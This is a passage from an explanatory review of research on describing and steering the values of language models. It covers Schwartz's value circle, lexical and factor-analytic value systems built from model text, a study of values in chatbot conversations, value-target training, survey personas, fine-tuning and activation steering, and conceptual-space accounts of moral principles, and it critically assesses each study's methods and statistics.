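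A moral may also have no label because it expresses no value. One reader's moral was "Fate always finds you", which is a claim about how the world works and may not express a value. To find out whether Schwartz's list is incomplete, people would have to read the unlabelled morals and separate those that express a value missing from the list from those that express none.

Both labellers found no value in far more of the human morals than of the model-written ones, so this difference doesn't depend on how readily a labeller sees a value. The researchers may have widened it by replacing about 12% of the human morals for looking too much like AI output. Habits the labellers share with the models that wrote the morals could also have widened it. In the study of 25 models, the models' self-ratings of a trait called responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with other models' ratings of their behaviour,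 but at only 0.18 with people's ratings. So even if a chatbot's questionnaire scores matched the values another model found in its writing, researchers would still need human readers to check the labels.

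## Do language models need value categories of their own?

Schwartz derives his values from bodily needs, social coordination and the survival of groups. A language model has no body, relatives or social rank, so we may not learn much from its scores for hedonism, tradition or power. Models may also differ from each other in ways that lists of human values barely cover, such as how much weight they give to evidence. *Beyond Human Norms* (Biedma, Yi and colleagues, 2024) argues that hedonism and tradition have little relevance to systems that learn without experience. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), a study by the AI company Anthropic, adds that few of the human frameworks it examined included values like "logical coherence".

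A model without a body still advises people who have one. If someone asks whether to spend their savings on a holiday, the reply will favour either pleasure or security. Human categories can therefore describe a model's advice even if they describe nothing it wants. Other categories might still describe the differences between models better, and several groups have tried to build them from models' own words.

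### Asking models for words

Researchers who build lists of human values from dictionaries assume that important values end up as words. Biedma and colleagues applied this idea to models in a method they call ValueLex. They asked more than 30 models, in 15 different phrasings, for words that describe their values. By varying settings such as temperature they got 525 "respondents", who produced 43,884 words, 197 of them distinct. Factor analysis grouped words that tended to appear in the same answers, a second step grouped them by meaning, and GPT-4 named the results:

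- competence, with words such as accuracy and efficiency
- character, with words such as empathy and kindness
- integrity, with words such as fairness and transparency

They got a different result from models trained only to predict text. These models used 564 distinct words, which fell into four groups resembling Schwartz's higher-order values. One such model, LLaMA, listed family, money, health and faith. Tulu 2, which had instruction training, listed confidentiality, competence and integrity. The special categories therefore seem to come from training models to be assistants, and they resemble the requirements for that job. A developer who trained a model for a different job might get different categories.

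Word lists are also poor evidence about how values relate to each other. A model that has just written "honesty" will probably not add "truthfulness", so two words for nearly the same value may seldom appear together. The task also never required a model to choose between competence and kindness, so it could hardly have revealed a conflict between them. It therefore gives little support to Biedma and colleagues' conclusion that the models' dimensions don't inherently conflict the way achievement and benevolence can in people.

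### From model text to five factors

In *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) rely mainly on text that models write when they aren't describing themselves, though one of their four sources is the words from ValueLex. They use language models for most of the work.

The first model breaks replies into short statements that express a value. In Ye and colleagues' example, a story about someone who hands found money to a police officer yields a statement about acting generously. A second model names the values behind each statement, here honesty and altruism. This produced 1,183 distinct names across the four sources. Ye and colleagues then removed near-duplicates, judging by shared wording and similar meaning. They kept the more frequent name, so "well-being" replaced "health", and ended up with 123 values.

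Next, Ye and colleagues needed subjects whose scores would vary. They combined 33 models with 21 prompts to get 693 subjects, and gave each subject 123 requests for advice, each written to bring out one value. A third model scored how far the replies supported or opposed every value on the list. They then ran PCA on the correlations between the 123 values. The components shrank quickly until about the fifth or sixth, then more slowly. They kept five because those were reliable, and dropped values that blurred the pattern or lowered reliability, which left 92 values.

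| Factor | Values | Highest loadings | Alpha | Main correlations with Schwartz's values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social responsibility | 43 | Equity, empathy, teamwork | 0.96 | Benevolence 0.65, universalism 0.41 |
| Risk-taking | 24 | Challenge, boldness, adventure | 0.92 | Security −0.78, conformity −0.72, self-direction 0.60 |
| Rule-following | 15 | Realism, order, responsibility | 0.84 | Security 0.62, conformity 0.42 |
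| Self-competence | 6 | Confidence, impact, proactivity | 0.76 | Achievement 0.66, stimulation 0.31 |
| Rationality | 4 | Objectivity, reliance on evidence, logic | 0.72 | Universalism 0.47, hedonism −0.27 |

Rationality has the lowest alpha mainly because it has only four values. The formula for standardised alpha gives an average correlation of about 0.39 among those four, slightly higher than the average of about 0.34 among the 43 values in social responsibility.

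Most of the factors in the table resemble Schwartz's values. Risk-taking correlates at 0.59 with openness to change and −0.69 with conservation, so it is close to Schwartz's contrast between the two. Social responsibility overlaps with self-transcendence, and self-competence with achievement. The factors also conflict, contrary to what Biedma and colleagues concluded, since risk-taking and rule-following correlate at −0.55. Ye and colleagues report that the five factors form a circle, but this is a much easier test than arranging Schwartz's 19 values, because five factors have only ten correlations between them.

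Rationality is the one factor without a close match in Schwartz's list. Ye and colleagues interpret this as a difference between models and people, and note that models are often more rational than people. But a low correlation with Schwartz's ten values only means that those values don't capture rationality. People may differ just as much in how strongly they value evidence, and the Basic Value Survey, a questionnaire for humans, has an item on knowledge. The mismatch could therefore reflect a gap in Schwartz's list rather than a difference between models and people.

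The prompts are a bigger problem. One of the 21 was an instruction to be a helpful assistant, so only 33 of the 693 subjects answered without an assigned value. Each of the other 20 was an instruction to desire something in particular, such as "obeying all rules and laws", and together they covered Schwartz's 19 values plus animal welfare. They were adapted from the value anchors of Rozen and colleagues, which had produced a human-like circle of values in models' answers. Much of the variation therefore probably comes from prompts spread around Schwartz's circle, which made a factor resembling openness against conservation likely to appear. Rationality is the more interesting discovery because none of the prompts assigned objectivity or logic as a value.

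It also means that the five factors may not describe how models differ when nobody steers them, although describing those differences was the main reason for wanting new categories. Ye and colleagues couldn't have checked this with the 33 unsteered subjects alone, because 33 is far too few for a reliable analysis of 123 values.

### Does the new system beat Schwartz's?

Ye and colleagues compared their five factors with Schwartz's four higher-order values and his ten basic values. They tested how well each set reproduces the correlations between the narrower values, and how well models' scores on that set predict which of two models is safer.

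| | Five factors | Schwartz's four | Schwartz's ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative fit index (CFI) | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| Root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Accuracy in predicting safety | 87% ± 9 | 81% ± 15 | 74% ± 16 |

The first index is

CFI = 1 − misfit of the model / misfit if no values were related.

A CFI of 0.68 means the five factors remove 68% of the misfit left by assuming all the values are unrelated. Researchers usually want at least 0.90, and all three systems fall far short. RMSEA measures the misfit that remains, adjusted for the model's complexity, so lower is better. All three systems exceed the common limit of 0.08, and the new system is slightly the worst.

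It is odd for the same system to be best on one index and worst on the other. If the three tests had used the same data and the same values, the system with the highest CFI would almost certainly have had the lowest RMSEA. Two other indexes that Ye and colleagues report, AIC and BIC, suggest what happened. Both penalise a model for each number it has to estimate, and they differ by

BIC − AIC = k × (ln n − 2),

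where k is how many numbers the model estimates and n is how many subjects there are. With 693 subjects, the reported differences of 880 and 1,144 give k = 194 for the five factors and k = 252 for Schwartz's four. A five-factor model of 92 values estimates 92 loadings, 92 amounts of noise and 10 correlations between factors, which makes exactly 194. A four-factor model reaches 252 if it covers 123 values (123 + 123 + 6).

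So Ye and colleagues seem to have tested their own system on the 92 values they had kept, and Schwartz's four on all 123, including the 31 they had dropped. The same arithmetic gives 103 values for Schwartz's ten. If this is right, the CFI figures are based on different sets of values and aren't directly comparable, and the gap between 0.68 and 0.56 could come largely from the dropped values.

Schwartz's categories were also at a disadvantage because an embedding model assigned every narrow value to the Schwartz category closest to it in meaning, even values such as "logic" and "punctuality" that may not belong in any of them. Nobody wrote these items to measure Schwartz's values, and a poor fit may reflect the sorting as much as the theory.

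Ye and colleagues built the factors for their own system on half of the data and tested them on the other half, which is good practice. But half of the 693 subjects is too few by their own rule of five subjects per value, so they resampled, which repeats subjects without adding information. Unless they kept all 21 versions of each model together, the same models also appeared in both halves.

The safety test is closer to something developers care about. Each model gets a safety score, a weighted sum of its value scores, and the difference between two models' scores determines the predicted probability that the first is safer. Guessing would be right half the time. The five factors did best, but their accuracy ranged from 78% to 96%, against 66% to 96% for Schwartz's four, so the difference could easily be chance. Ye and colleagues list safety scores for only 17 models, so accuracy depends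 heavily on which ones end up in the test. With so few models, a system with ten weights can also easily pick up quirks of the ones it was fitted to, which may be why Schwartz's ten values did worse than his four.

All three accuracies are probably inflated, because the value scores came from replies to prompts taken from the safety benchmark itself. If a model explains how to commit a crime, the same kind of reply may lower both its rule-following score and its safety score. The test therefore partly measures whether two ways of grading similar text agree.

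Ye and colleagues also argue that their list covers more of what people discuss with chatbots. In 512 real conversations, they found an average of 47.6 of their 123 values per conversation, and at least six in every one, while Schwartz's ten values covered 93% of the conversations. However, a list twelve times as long will naturally cover more. The high average also suggests that the labelling model assigns values too readily.

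### A tree built from real conversations

Huang and colleagues studied how one widely used assistant behaves with its own users, which none of the work above did. They started with 700,000 conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude between 18 and 25 February 2025, and kept the 308,210 in which the reply required judgement, not just facts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, long since replaced, had produced 91% of the full sample. It also listed the values that each conversation's replies expressed.

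This gave 3,307 distinct values. A program grouped them by similarity of meaning, first into 266 clusters, then 26, then five. Claude drafted the cluster names and the researchers edited them.

| Top category | Share of all value labels | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Practical | 31.4% | Efficiency, quality, use of resources |
| Epistemic | 22.2% | Rigour, logic, learning |
| Social | 21.4% | Relationships, community, respect |
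| Protective | 13.9% | Safety, ethics, prevention of harm |
| Personal | 11.1% | Growth, autonomy, self-expression |

More than half of the labels are practical or epistemic, which supports the view that lists of human values neglect much of what guides an assistant's replies. But the figure depends on Huang and colleagues' very broad definition of a value, which covers any consideration of what is good or right that appears to influence a reply. In one of their examples, a user asks for shorter product titles for plastic chillies and artificial desserts, and the labels are helpfulness, efficiency, clarity and practical competence. Schwartz would probably class most of these as features of good work rather than goals that guide a life. The shares would probably also have been different for the same model if users had mostly asked for advice about their families.

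A value label can also describe the task instead of the model. Huang and colleagues mention that "religious devotion" shapes the prayers Claude writes on request, but they doubt that one can say Claude holds that value. Claude expressed the same value as the user 20.1% of the time when it supported the user's value, compared with 1.2% when it strongly resisted.

The researchers told the program to produce five top categories, so the number five isn't a finding. The tree shows which labels mean similar things, not which values rise and fall together in Claude's replies. It can put "patient wellbeing" and "child safety" on the same branch, but unlike Schwartz's circle, it can't predict trade-offs, such as whether a model that gives more weight to safety gives less to autonomy.

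Huang and colleagues found an apparent equivalent in Claude for every one of Schwartz's values, so the tree doesn't show that human values are missing from Claude either. Stimulation, for example, appears as intellectual curiosity and playfulness. They suggest that AI systems may still need their own framework, because the values most common across Claude's tasks concern service and knowledge. That is a good reason to add categories, but a weaker reason to discard Schwartz's.

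Using thousands of finer value categories doesn't guarantee better predictions of how a model will behave. *brief explorations in llm value rankings* used 3,302 values based on those from Claude's conversations, and 43,960 questions that each give a model the chance to express two of them. The rankings sometimes predicted how models behaved on other questions, but not consistently.

### What a separate scale gives up

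A developer can use a scale made for language models to check whether a new version of a chatbot is less objective than the last one, but not whether the chatbot shares its users' priorities, because no users have scores on that scale. Zhang and colleagues could place 106 models among some 95,000 people only because both had scores on the same ten values, even if the labels on those scores are doubtful. They could also check which models come close to the rarest type of person, who scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction.

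Scores in Ye and colleagues' system run from −1, when a model's replies oppose a value, to +1, when they support it. A score of 0.5 for risk-taking would mean that a model's advice leans towards risk, but we couldn't tell from it whether the model favours risk more than a typical person does.

The published correlations allow only a rough translation into Schwartz's values. Risk-taking and security share about 61% of their variation (0.78 squared), but rationality shares only 22% with universalism, its closest match. These figures come from language models, and the values may be related differently in people.

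*Values in the Wild* labelled the values of both users and Claude, but not on a shared scale. To protect users' privacy, Huang and colleagues counted only the values that users stated outright, while for Claude they also counted values implied by its choices. That difference alone could explain why they found no human values in 54.9% of conversations but no AI values in only 1.4%.

When people and models have answered the same items, researchers can at least test whether a score means the same thing for both. A scale used only for models avoids this question, but researchers can't use it to compare models with people.

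Researchers could ask people to write replies to the same 123 requests for advice and score them in the same way. The comparison wouldn't require models and people to have similar minds. In their review of psychometric research on models, Ye and colleagues define a construct in a model as a systematic pattern in its responses, with no claim about an inner state, and people's written advice has patterns too. If people's replies also differed in objectivity, rationality could go on a common map beside Schwartz's values, as animal welfare might. If they didn't, the evidence that models need a category of their own would be much stronger.

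## Can a model be moved to a chosen point on a value map?

If models and people can be placed on the same map, a developer can pick a point on it and train a model until its replies score close to that point. Yao, Yi and colleagues proposed doing this with Schwartz's ten values in *Value FULCRA* (2023). They wanted to replace lists of forbidden outputs, such as insults or privacy breaches, with a goal broad enough to cover harms nobody has listed yet. Their example is workplace manipulation, which existing safety benchmarks omitted but the ten values can describe.

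The method needs an evaluator, a model that reads a reply and scores it +1 for each value it supports, −1 for each value it opposes and 0 for each value with no clear connection. When a user asked what hitmen cost, one reply warned that hiring a hitman is illegal and was labeled +1 for conformity, security and benevolence. Another reply quoted prices and was labeled +1 for achievement, because it completed the task, and −1 for conformity and security.

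To train the evaluator, Yao and colleagues collected labels for 5,000 replies to 2,500 questions, most of which testers had written to provoke harmful answers. GPT-4 labelled each reply under five different prompts, and a majority vote decided the label. Three people with master's degrees in psychology reviewed the replies whose labels differed most across the five prompts.

The best evaluator matched these labels 83.2% of the time, but some were easy to match. It matched 94.4% of the labels for stimulation, probably because few replies to such questions have anything to do with excitement, so 0 is nearly always correct. It matched only 63.0% of the labels for benevolence. A model trained on these scores will also learn some of the evaluator's mistakes.

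### From a profile to a training signal

Yao and colleagues suggest three sources for the target profile. Experts could choose it, researchers could compute it from a country's answers to the European Social Survey, or a single user could fill in a questionnaire. Reinforcement learning then has the model write many replies and makes the ones closer to the target more likely in future. With target scores t and evaluator scores v, the quantity to shrink is

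distance = |t₁ − v₁| + |t₂ − v₂| + … + |t₁₀ − v₁₀|,

averaged over many prompts and replies. The first version of *Value FULCRA* described this objective but reported no training. Later experiments use it under the name BaseAlign.

In an invented example, the target is 0.8 for benevolence, 0.5 for security and 0.2 for achievement. A user asks whether to leave a steady job to help a friend's struggling company. One reply suggests helping at weekends and keeping the salary. It scores 1, 1 and 0, so its distance from the target is 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.9. Another reply mentions only the chance of a big success. It scores 0, 0 and 1, so its distance is 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.8 = 2.1. Training makes replies like the first more likely.

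The distance is calculated for each reply separately, so training pushes each reply toward the target instead of matching the model's average to it. Suppose the target for benevolence is 0.8, and a model supports benevolence (a score of 1) in 80% of its replies and is neutral (a score of 0) in the rest. Its average matches the target, but its average distance on that value is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. A model that supports benevolence every time has a distance of only 0.2. When the evaluator can only answer −1, 0 or 1, the objective effectively rounds each target to the nearest of those numbers, and most differences between two countries' survey profiles would disappear. Finer scores would solve the rounding problem, but the objective would still penalize any reply that didn't express the whole profile, even a reply to a request for a recipe.

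### Inferring the target from people's choices

Instead of choosing a target, Ye and colleagues inferred one from pairs of replies in which people had preferred one to the other. For each value, they looked for the target t that minimises

the sum over all pairs of |t − score of preferred reply| − |t − score of rejected reply|.

A good target is therefore close to the replies people chose and far from the ones they turned down. The best value of t is always one of the scores in the data, so a program can try them all.

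This formula tends to produce extreme targets. Suppose three preferred replies score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 on rule-following, and each rejected reply scores 0.2 less than its partner. The sum is 0.2 for a target of 0.2, −0.2 for a target of 0.4 and −0.6 for a target of 0.6. The formula picks the target with the lowest sum, 0.6, which is the highest score in the data, although the preferred replies average 0.4. With thousands of pairs, a slight but general preference for more rule-following would set the target at the score of the most rule-following reply in the data. The target is moderate only if people also reject replies for following rules too closely.

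Disagreement between people can make it impossible to choose a best target. If one person prefers a reply that scores 0.8 to one that scores −0.8, and another prefers the reverse, their terms cancel and every target is equally good. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes a single, consistent target.

The researchers trained models with Schwartz's ten values and with their own five factors, then measured how harmless and helpful the models were. The table also includes the original BaseAlign result, which used an evaluator built specifically for Schwartz's values.

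| Value system | Evaluator | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz's ten | Schwartz only | −1.52 | 2.15 |
| Schwartz's ten | Any value | −1.40 | 2.13 |
| Five factors | Any value | −1.26 | 2.16 |

Ye and colleagues describe their system's harmlessness as the "lowest", but its score of −1.26 is the highest of the three. If higher means safer, as the name suggests, the five-factor system did best. The version with Schwartz's values and the more general evaluator already shows nearly half of the gain over the original BaseAlign, 0.12 of 0.26, without the five factors. Helpfulness hardly differs. The comparison has no margins of error and no score for the model before training, so it is hard to say how much these differences matter.

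Tests of harmlessness and helpfulness are at least independent of the map. But a model can be harmless and helpful without having the target profile, so its scores on these tests can't show that training moved it to the chosen point.

### Personas built from survey answers

Prompting a model takes much less computation than training it. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) built prompts from the answers of real World Values Survey respondents. They took each person's answers to the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map and turned each answer into a sentence beginning with "You". The model then answered other survey questions as that person, and the researchers averaged the results over many such personas to get a prediction for the country.

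The sentences worked better when they prevented stereotyping, for instance by not letting opposition to homosexuality imply conservative views on everything else. They also worked better than showing the model the person's raw answers.

Abels and colleagues measured success by how well a model predicted a country's average answers to 35 other questions. They tested 12 models, including versions of GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4, on the United Kingdom and nine countries at the edges of the map. For most combinations of model and country, the value personas produced smaller errors than prompts that gave only a nationality or a person's age, sex and education. The gains were largest for countries that models usually predict badly, such as Ghana.

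The 35 questions are different from the ten that defined the personas, but they come from the same survey, and some are closely related to the ten. For example, the 35 include questions on the importance of religion, whether divorce is justifiable, and willingness to join a boycott, while the ten include the importance of God, abortion and petitions. Others, such as confidence in the police, are less closely related, and the personas did better on a wide range of questions.

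Averaging over personas still gave answers that were less varied than people's. Raising the temperature spreads the answers out, but it also pulls their average towards the middle of the scale. Abels and colleagues correct for this with

new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1/T) × exp(β × answer),

where T is the temperature and β is whatever number restores the original average. An invented five-point question shows the effect with T = 2:

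| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's probabilities | 1% | 4% | 15% | 70% | 10% | 3.84 |
| Higher temperature only | 5.4% | 10.9% | 21.0% | 45.5% | 17.2% | 3.58 |
| With the correction | 2.7% | 7.0% | 17.6% | 48.9% | 23.8% | 3.84 |

The corrected answers have nearly twice the variance of the original ones. When T was chosen using the other questions, their spread came much closer to that of human answers. The correction preserves the average by design, so it can't fix a wrong one.

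These personas can be used to forecast survey answers, but the model goes back to its usual answers once the prompt is removed. Even with the prompt in place, they might not change a chatbot's advice. The demographic personas that Song and colleagues tested changed only questionnaire answers, and nobody has shown that value personas change advice either.

### Retraining for the groups a model fits worst

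Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so the effect lasts. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) compared two small models' answers with those of 63 groups of people in China, Slovakia and the United States, such as American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education. They then trained each model on the most common answers that the five groups it matched worst gave to other survey questions. The training left the original weights unchanged and adjusted only small additions to them, which took less than 15 minutes.

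Czolgowski and Iyasele tested the model on a question about the importance of God, answered on a scale from 1 to 10. They had removed every question about religion from the training data, so a better match could not come from memorising the answer. They scored the mismatch between the model's answers and the group's from 0 to 1.

Bielik-11B, a Polish model, matched five American groups worst. After training, its mismatch fell for all five, by 16.8% on average. Qwen3-4B, a Chinese model, matched five Chinese groups worst, and training increased its average mismatch by 13.9%. Qwen is the smaller model and started further from its target groups, so we can't tell from this experiment why its training failed.

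Bielik's success looks less impressive when the other 58 groups are included:

| Groups not used for training | Average change in Bielik's mismatch | Groups improved |
|---|---|---|
| Slovak | −10.4% | 20 of 23 |
| American | +6.3% | 6 of 12 |
| Chinese | +50.2% | 3 of 23 |

Czolgowski and Iyasele suggest that Bielik learned how certain kinds of Americans answer surveys. If so, the other American groups should have improved too, but only half of them did. They also give a simpler explanation, that training pushed all of Bielik's answers up the scale. That improves its match with Americans and Slovaks, who are fairly religious on average, and worsens it with Chinese respondents, more than half of whom choose 1.

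The five groups that Bielik matches worst are now all Chinese. Its average mismatch is still slightly smaller for Chinese groups than for American ones, about 0.25 against 0.28, because it was much smaller before training. But across all 63 groups, training raised the average mismatch from about 0.23 to 0.245, so it made the model slightly worse on the question that was supposed to show the improvement.

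### Pushing along one axis at a time

A developer can also change a model's activations while it runs. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* does this for both axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map. The researchers gave three small models the same dilemma once with a secular choice and once with a traditional one, and averaged the difference in activations over many dilemmas. They then added a multiple of that average at four layers. They did the same for survival and self-expression.

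Pushing a model along either axis also moved it along the other, by 0.72 to 0.81 units for every unit in the intended direction. The researchers compare this to the human data, in which countries' positions on the two axes correlate at 0.47. But if countries vary equally on both axes, a country one unit higher on one axis is on average only about half a unit higher on the other, so the axes are more tightly linked in these models than among countries.

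This makes some points on the map hard to reach. Suppose one push moves a model by (1, 0.75), the other moves it by (0.75, 1), and the effects add up. To move the model one unit right without moving it up or down, a developer would need 2.3 units of the first push and 1.7 units of the second in reverse. In practice, the effect levels off as the push gets stronger, so such large pushes may not be available. The positions of traditional but self-expressive countries would be especially hard to reach.

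Combining the push with a detailed national persona brought all three models closer, on average, to the survey positions of Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam than either method did alone. The researchers measured this on 300 new dilemmas of the same kind as those they had used to compute the push. One version of the combined method also lowered accuracy on a general knowledge test, from 60.8% to 53.0% for Gemma and from 73.4% to 70.4% for Qwen.

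*Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (2025) reports better results with a method that intervenes only when needed and as little as possible. The method steers a model towards each of ten basic values without reducing performance or fluency, even when the prompt opposes that value. Strengthening one value is easier than moving a model to a chosen point on the map, which requires getting several values right at once.

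### A different tool for each value

Zhang and colleagues, who measured the values of 106 models, argue that developers who want to change a model's values should choose a method for each one. They treat a model's expressed values as the product of its weights (the "prior"), the prompt (the "environment") and any step-by-step reasoning before it answers ("cognition"). Their scheme tests how far each can move a value, then prescribes the one that needs the fewest resources to move it enough.

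The table shows some of the shifts for two small models. The two kinds of training are fine-tuning on example answers and training on preferences between answers.

| Model and value | Prompt | Reasoning | Examples | Preferences | Prescription |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, power | 0.165 | 0.500 | 0.835 | 0.495 | Training |
| Llama 3.2 3B, universalism | 0.240 | 0.366 | 0.390 | 0.268 | Reasoning |
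| Llama 3.2 3B, stimulation | 0.500 | 0.750 | 1.000 | 0.750 | Prompt |
| Qwen2.5-7B, stimulation | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.875 | 0.625 | Training |
| Qwen2.5-7B, benevolence | 0.522 | 0.224 | 0.620 | 0.253 | Prompt |
| Qwen2.5-7B, tradition | 0.192 | 0.143 | 0.227 | 0.093 | New pre-training |

A prompt was enough for 13 of the 20 combinations of model and value, which would save a developer a lot of training. But the scheme's prescriptions are not always easy to understand. For stimulation, it prescribes a prompt for Llama and training for Qwen, even though a prompt moved the value by 0.5 in both models and training on examples moved it further in Llama than in Qwen.

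It is also unclear how well the diagnosis predicts what will work. When Zhang and colleagues varied the situation described in the prompt, for example by adding economic pressure or social hierarchy, power was among the values that moved most and benevolence hardly moved. In the table, however, a steering prompt moved Llama's score for power by only 0.165 and its score for benevolence by 0.600. Describing a situation may affect a model differently from steering it towards a target. If so, a developer can't use the effects of one to predict the effects of the other.

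Zhang and colleagues report that their scheme steers models more precisely than training them on all the data, and doesn't reduce their general ability. But they measure success by movement in the same ten scores they used to compare models with people, and the labels on those scores are doubtful. A model could move towards a target high in stimulation just by calling friends "very important", even if it never advised anyone to take a risk.

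## Can a map of values replace a definition?

Suppose an 84-year-old woman who has fallen twice wants to keep living alone. Her daughter wants her to move to a care home, and the family asks an AI assistant for advice. The assistant can easily recognise the conflict from the Schwartz circle, where self-direction belongs to openness to change and security belongs to the opposite region, conservation. But it can't learn from the circle what independence and safety require for this woman, or which should give way.

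Most definitions of "value" wouldn't tell the assistant what to do either. If a value is a systematic preference, then the mother values living alone and the daughter values her mother's safety, which the assistant already knew. So a map can be a good substitute for a definition without solving the family's problem, as long as it does at least as much as a definition would.

### Agreeing on positions

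Philosophers still disagree about whether colour is a property of surfaces or something in the viewer's experience. Printers work without an answer by using colour spaces such as CIELAB, which gives every shade a position on three dimensions. *Similarity-based reasoning in conceptual spaces* describes these as luminosity, saturation and hue. Two people with opposite theories of colour can use the space to agree that a sample is too close to orange. In the same way, someone who thinks values are preferences and someone who thinks they are facts about what is good can agree that the mother rates self-direction above security.

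Surveys can also prove a map wrong, whereas no survey could refute the definition of values as systematic preferences. Researchers have tested the circle in dozens of countries, so an assistant that uses it to look for conflicts is not relying on a designer's guess.

The analogy with colour is weak in one respect. Distances in a colour space reflect how similar shades look to people, whereas two values are close together on the circle when people who prize one tend to prize the other. Those distances can differ between populations, as they do where the circle flattens, even if everyone understands the values in the same way.

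A little evidence suggests that values close together on the map are also close in meaning. Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues (2022), in *What values should an agent align with?*, had crowd workers read descriptions of Schwartz's ten values and rate how distinguishable pairs of them were from 1 to 5. Tradition and conformity, which are neighbours on the map, scored 1.67, while self-direction and conformity scored 5. Only three people rated each pair, but they were judging the concepts rather than reporting their own priorities.

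A map may also suit the way people use concepts. A definition is usually expected to list conditions that every value meets and nothing else does. According to *Conceptual Spaces for Conceptual Engineering?*, psychologists have found little support for the idea that people apply concepts by checking such a list. People seem to judge how similar a thing is to a typical example, or to several examples they know. A robin, for instance, is a more typical bird than a penguin. A circle that researchers can divide into seven, ten or 19 values fits this account well, since the exact boundary between conformity and tradition matters little.

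However, this only shows that the boundaries between values are blurred. The circle can't show whether cheerfulness is a value at all, because it includes only things that researchers had already counted as values. To map the boundary between values and other things, researchers would have to ask people how typical a value cheerfulness is compared with, say, honesty.

The forum post *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* gives another reason to hope that a simple map is enough. If human values vary along only a few dimensions, an AI system needs far fewer examples of people's choices to learn them. The post suggests testing this by having people compare value-related options in pairs and measuring how well their answers predict further choices. With about ten dimensions, predictions should improve quickly up to roughly 150 comparisons and slowly after that. If they kept improving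 quickly well past that point, ten scores would be leaving out a lot. The result is hard to guess. In the Cardiff study, 19 value scores explained at most a quarter of the variation in each outcome, but some of the rest must come from habit and circumstance rather than from values the scores left out.

### Judging cases by their neighbours

The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors developed the theory of conceptual spaces, in which a concept is a region of a space and the distance between two things represents how dissimilar they are. The philosopher Martin Peterson applied it to ethics, treating a moral principle as a region that contains the cases it covers. Together they have proposed measuring the value alignment of AI systems by representing values and norms as regions and estimating how well a system's judgements fit them.

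An invented version of the family's problem shows how such a measure could work. Suppose people agree that respect for autonomy should take priority when a healthy 70-year-old wants to go on climbing ladders, and that precaution should take priority when a man with advanced dementia keeps leaving the gas on. The ladder case is at (0, 0) and the gas case is at (5, 0). If people's similarity judgements place the mother at (2, 1), she is 2.2 units from the ladder case and 3.2 from the gas case, so autonomy applies. If an AI system's judgements place her at (3, 1), the distances are reversed and the system applies precaution. Over many cases, a researcher could count how often the system and people reach the same principle, or measure how far apart they place each case.

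This is closer to advice than the Schwartz circle, because the points are situations instead of values. But the mother resembles the man with dementia in needing help, and the ladder climber in understanding the risk she is taking, and it isn't clear which similarity should count. Critics of Peterson's work have argued that moral similarity judgements are underspecified and subjective. Verheyen and Peterson (2020), in *Can we Use Conceptual Spaces to Model Moral Principles?*, answered with data from 475 students and concluded that moral principles can be treated as regions in a space built from such judgements. That is a reasonable answer to the worry that the judgements are too vague to produce any structure, but it doesn't show that the students attended to the right similarities. Somebody also still has to decide which principle applies to each reference case.

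### Who chooses the questions?

Writing a survey about values requires some idea of what a value is, and the two best-known maps started from different ideas. Schwartz looked for goals that hold across situations, and independence and safety ended up in opposing regions of his map. Inglehart and Welzel looked for questions that separate societies. On their map, wanting children to learn independence counts towards the vertical axis, and putting economic and physical security first counts towards the horizontal one, so a society can place a high value on both independence and security.

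The two maps are compatible because their questions are about different things. A person can want children to be independent without wanting to live alone at 84. But an assistant that took its list of conflicts from the Inglehart–Welzel map would have no particular reason to expect a conflict here.

A defender of maps can reply that starting assumptions can be revised. People built thermometers before they had a good theory of heat, then used the readings to improve both. Schwartz similarly revised his circle when he moved tradition outside conformity. This reply works as long as the data can show that an assumption was wrong. It is much weaker for a formative index, because the choice of questions defines what the index measures.

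Another option is to let the people affected decide what goes into the measure. The philosopher Miguel Ohnesorge describes a growing consensus that measures of value-laden concepts can be both accurate and legitimate if the choices behind them reflect stakeholders' values. He objects that this view assumes there are many workable ways to build such a measure for stakeholders to choose from. In his example from seismology, researchers had to disregard stakeholders' values when they designed and tested the measure.

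Value maps may face the same constraint. Schwartz dropped spirituality because it formed a distinct region in fewer than half of his samples. If the mother wants to stay in her house because it is next to her church, she might reasonably want spirituality on the map. Adding it could make the map better for her but less accurate about which values people in most countries distinguish.

### What people endorse and what an assistant should advise

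Suppose a national survey finds that 80% of adults rate security above self-direction, and a woman is deciding whether to make a move that would give her more security but less self-direction. It doesn't follow from the survey that she should move. She may belong to the other 20%, and the conclusion would need a further premise about whose priorities count.

Many definitions leave out that premise too. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) at least addresses the matter by defining values as facts about what is good or bad and what people ought to promote. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) object that this is too vague to put into practice. They have a point, since the family could accept the definition and still not know whether living alone is good for the mother. The choice is often between something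 researchers can measure that leaves open what ought to happen and something that addresses that question but that nobody knows how to measure.

Gabriel thinks AI developers should look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, rather than wait for the true moral principles. A map would help because it shows where people disagree and how widely. But a questionnaire rating takes a few seconds, which leaves little time for reflection. The daughter might rate security highly in a survey, then change her mind after an evening hearing what her mother dreads about a care home. Researchers could survey people before and after conversations like this. This would show how their ratings changed, but not whether they had good reasons for changing them.

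### One word, two meanings

Two people, such as a mother and her daughter, can have the same value profile and still want different things. For the mother, security might mean familiar rooms and neighbours she trusts, while for the daughter it might mean that someone will come within minutes if her mother falls.

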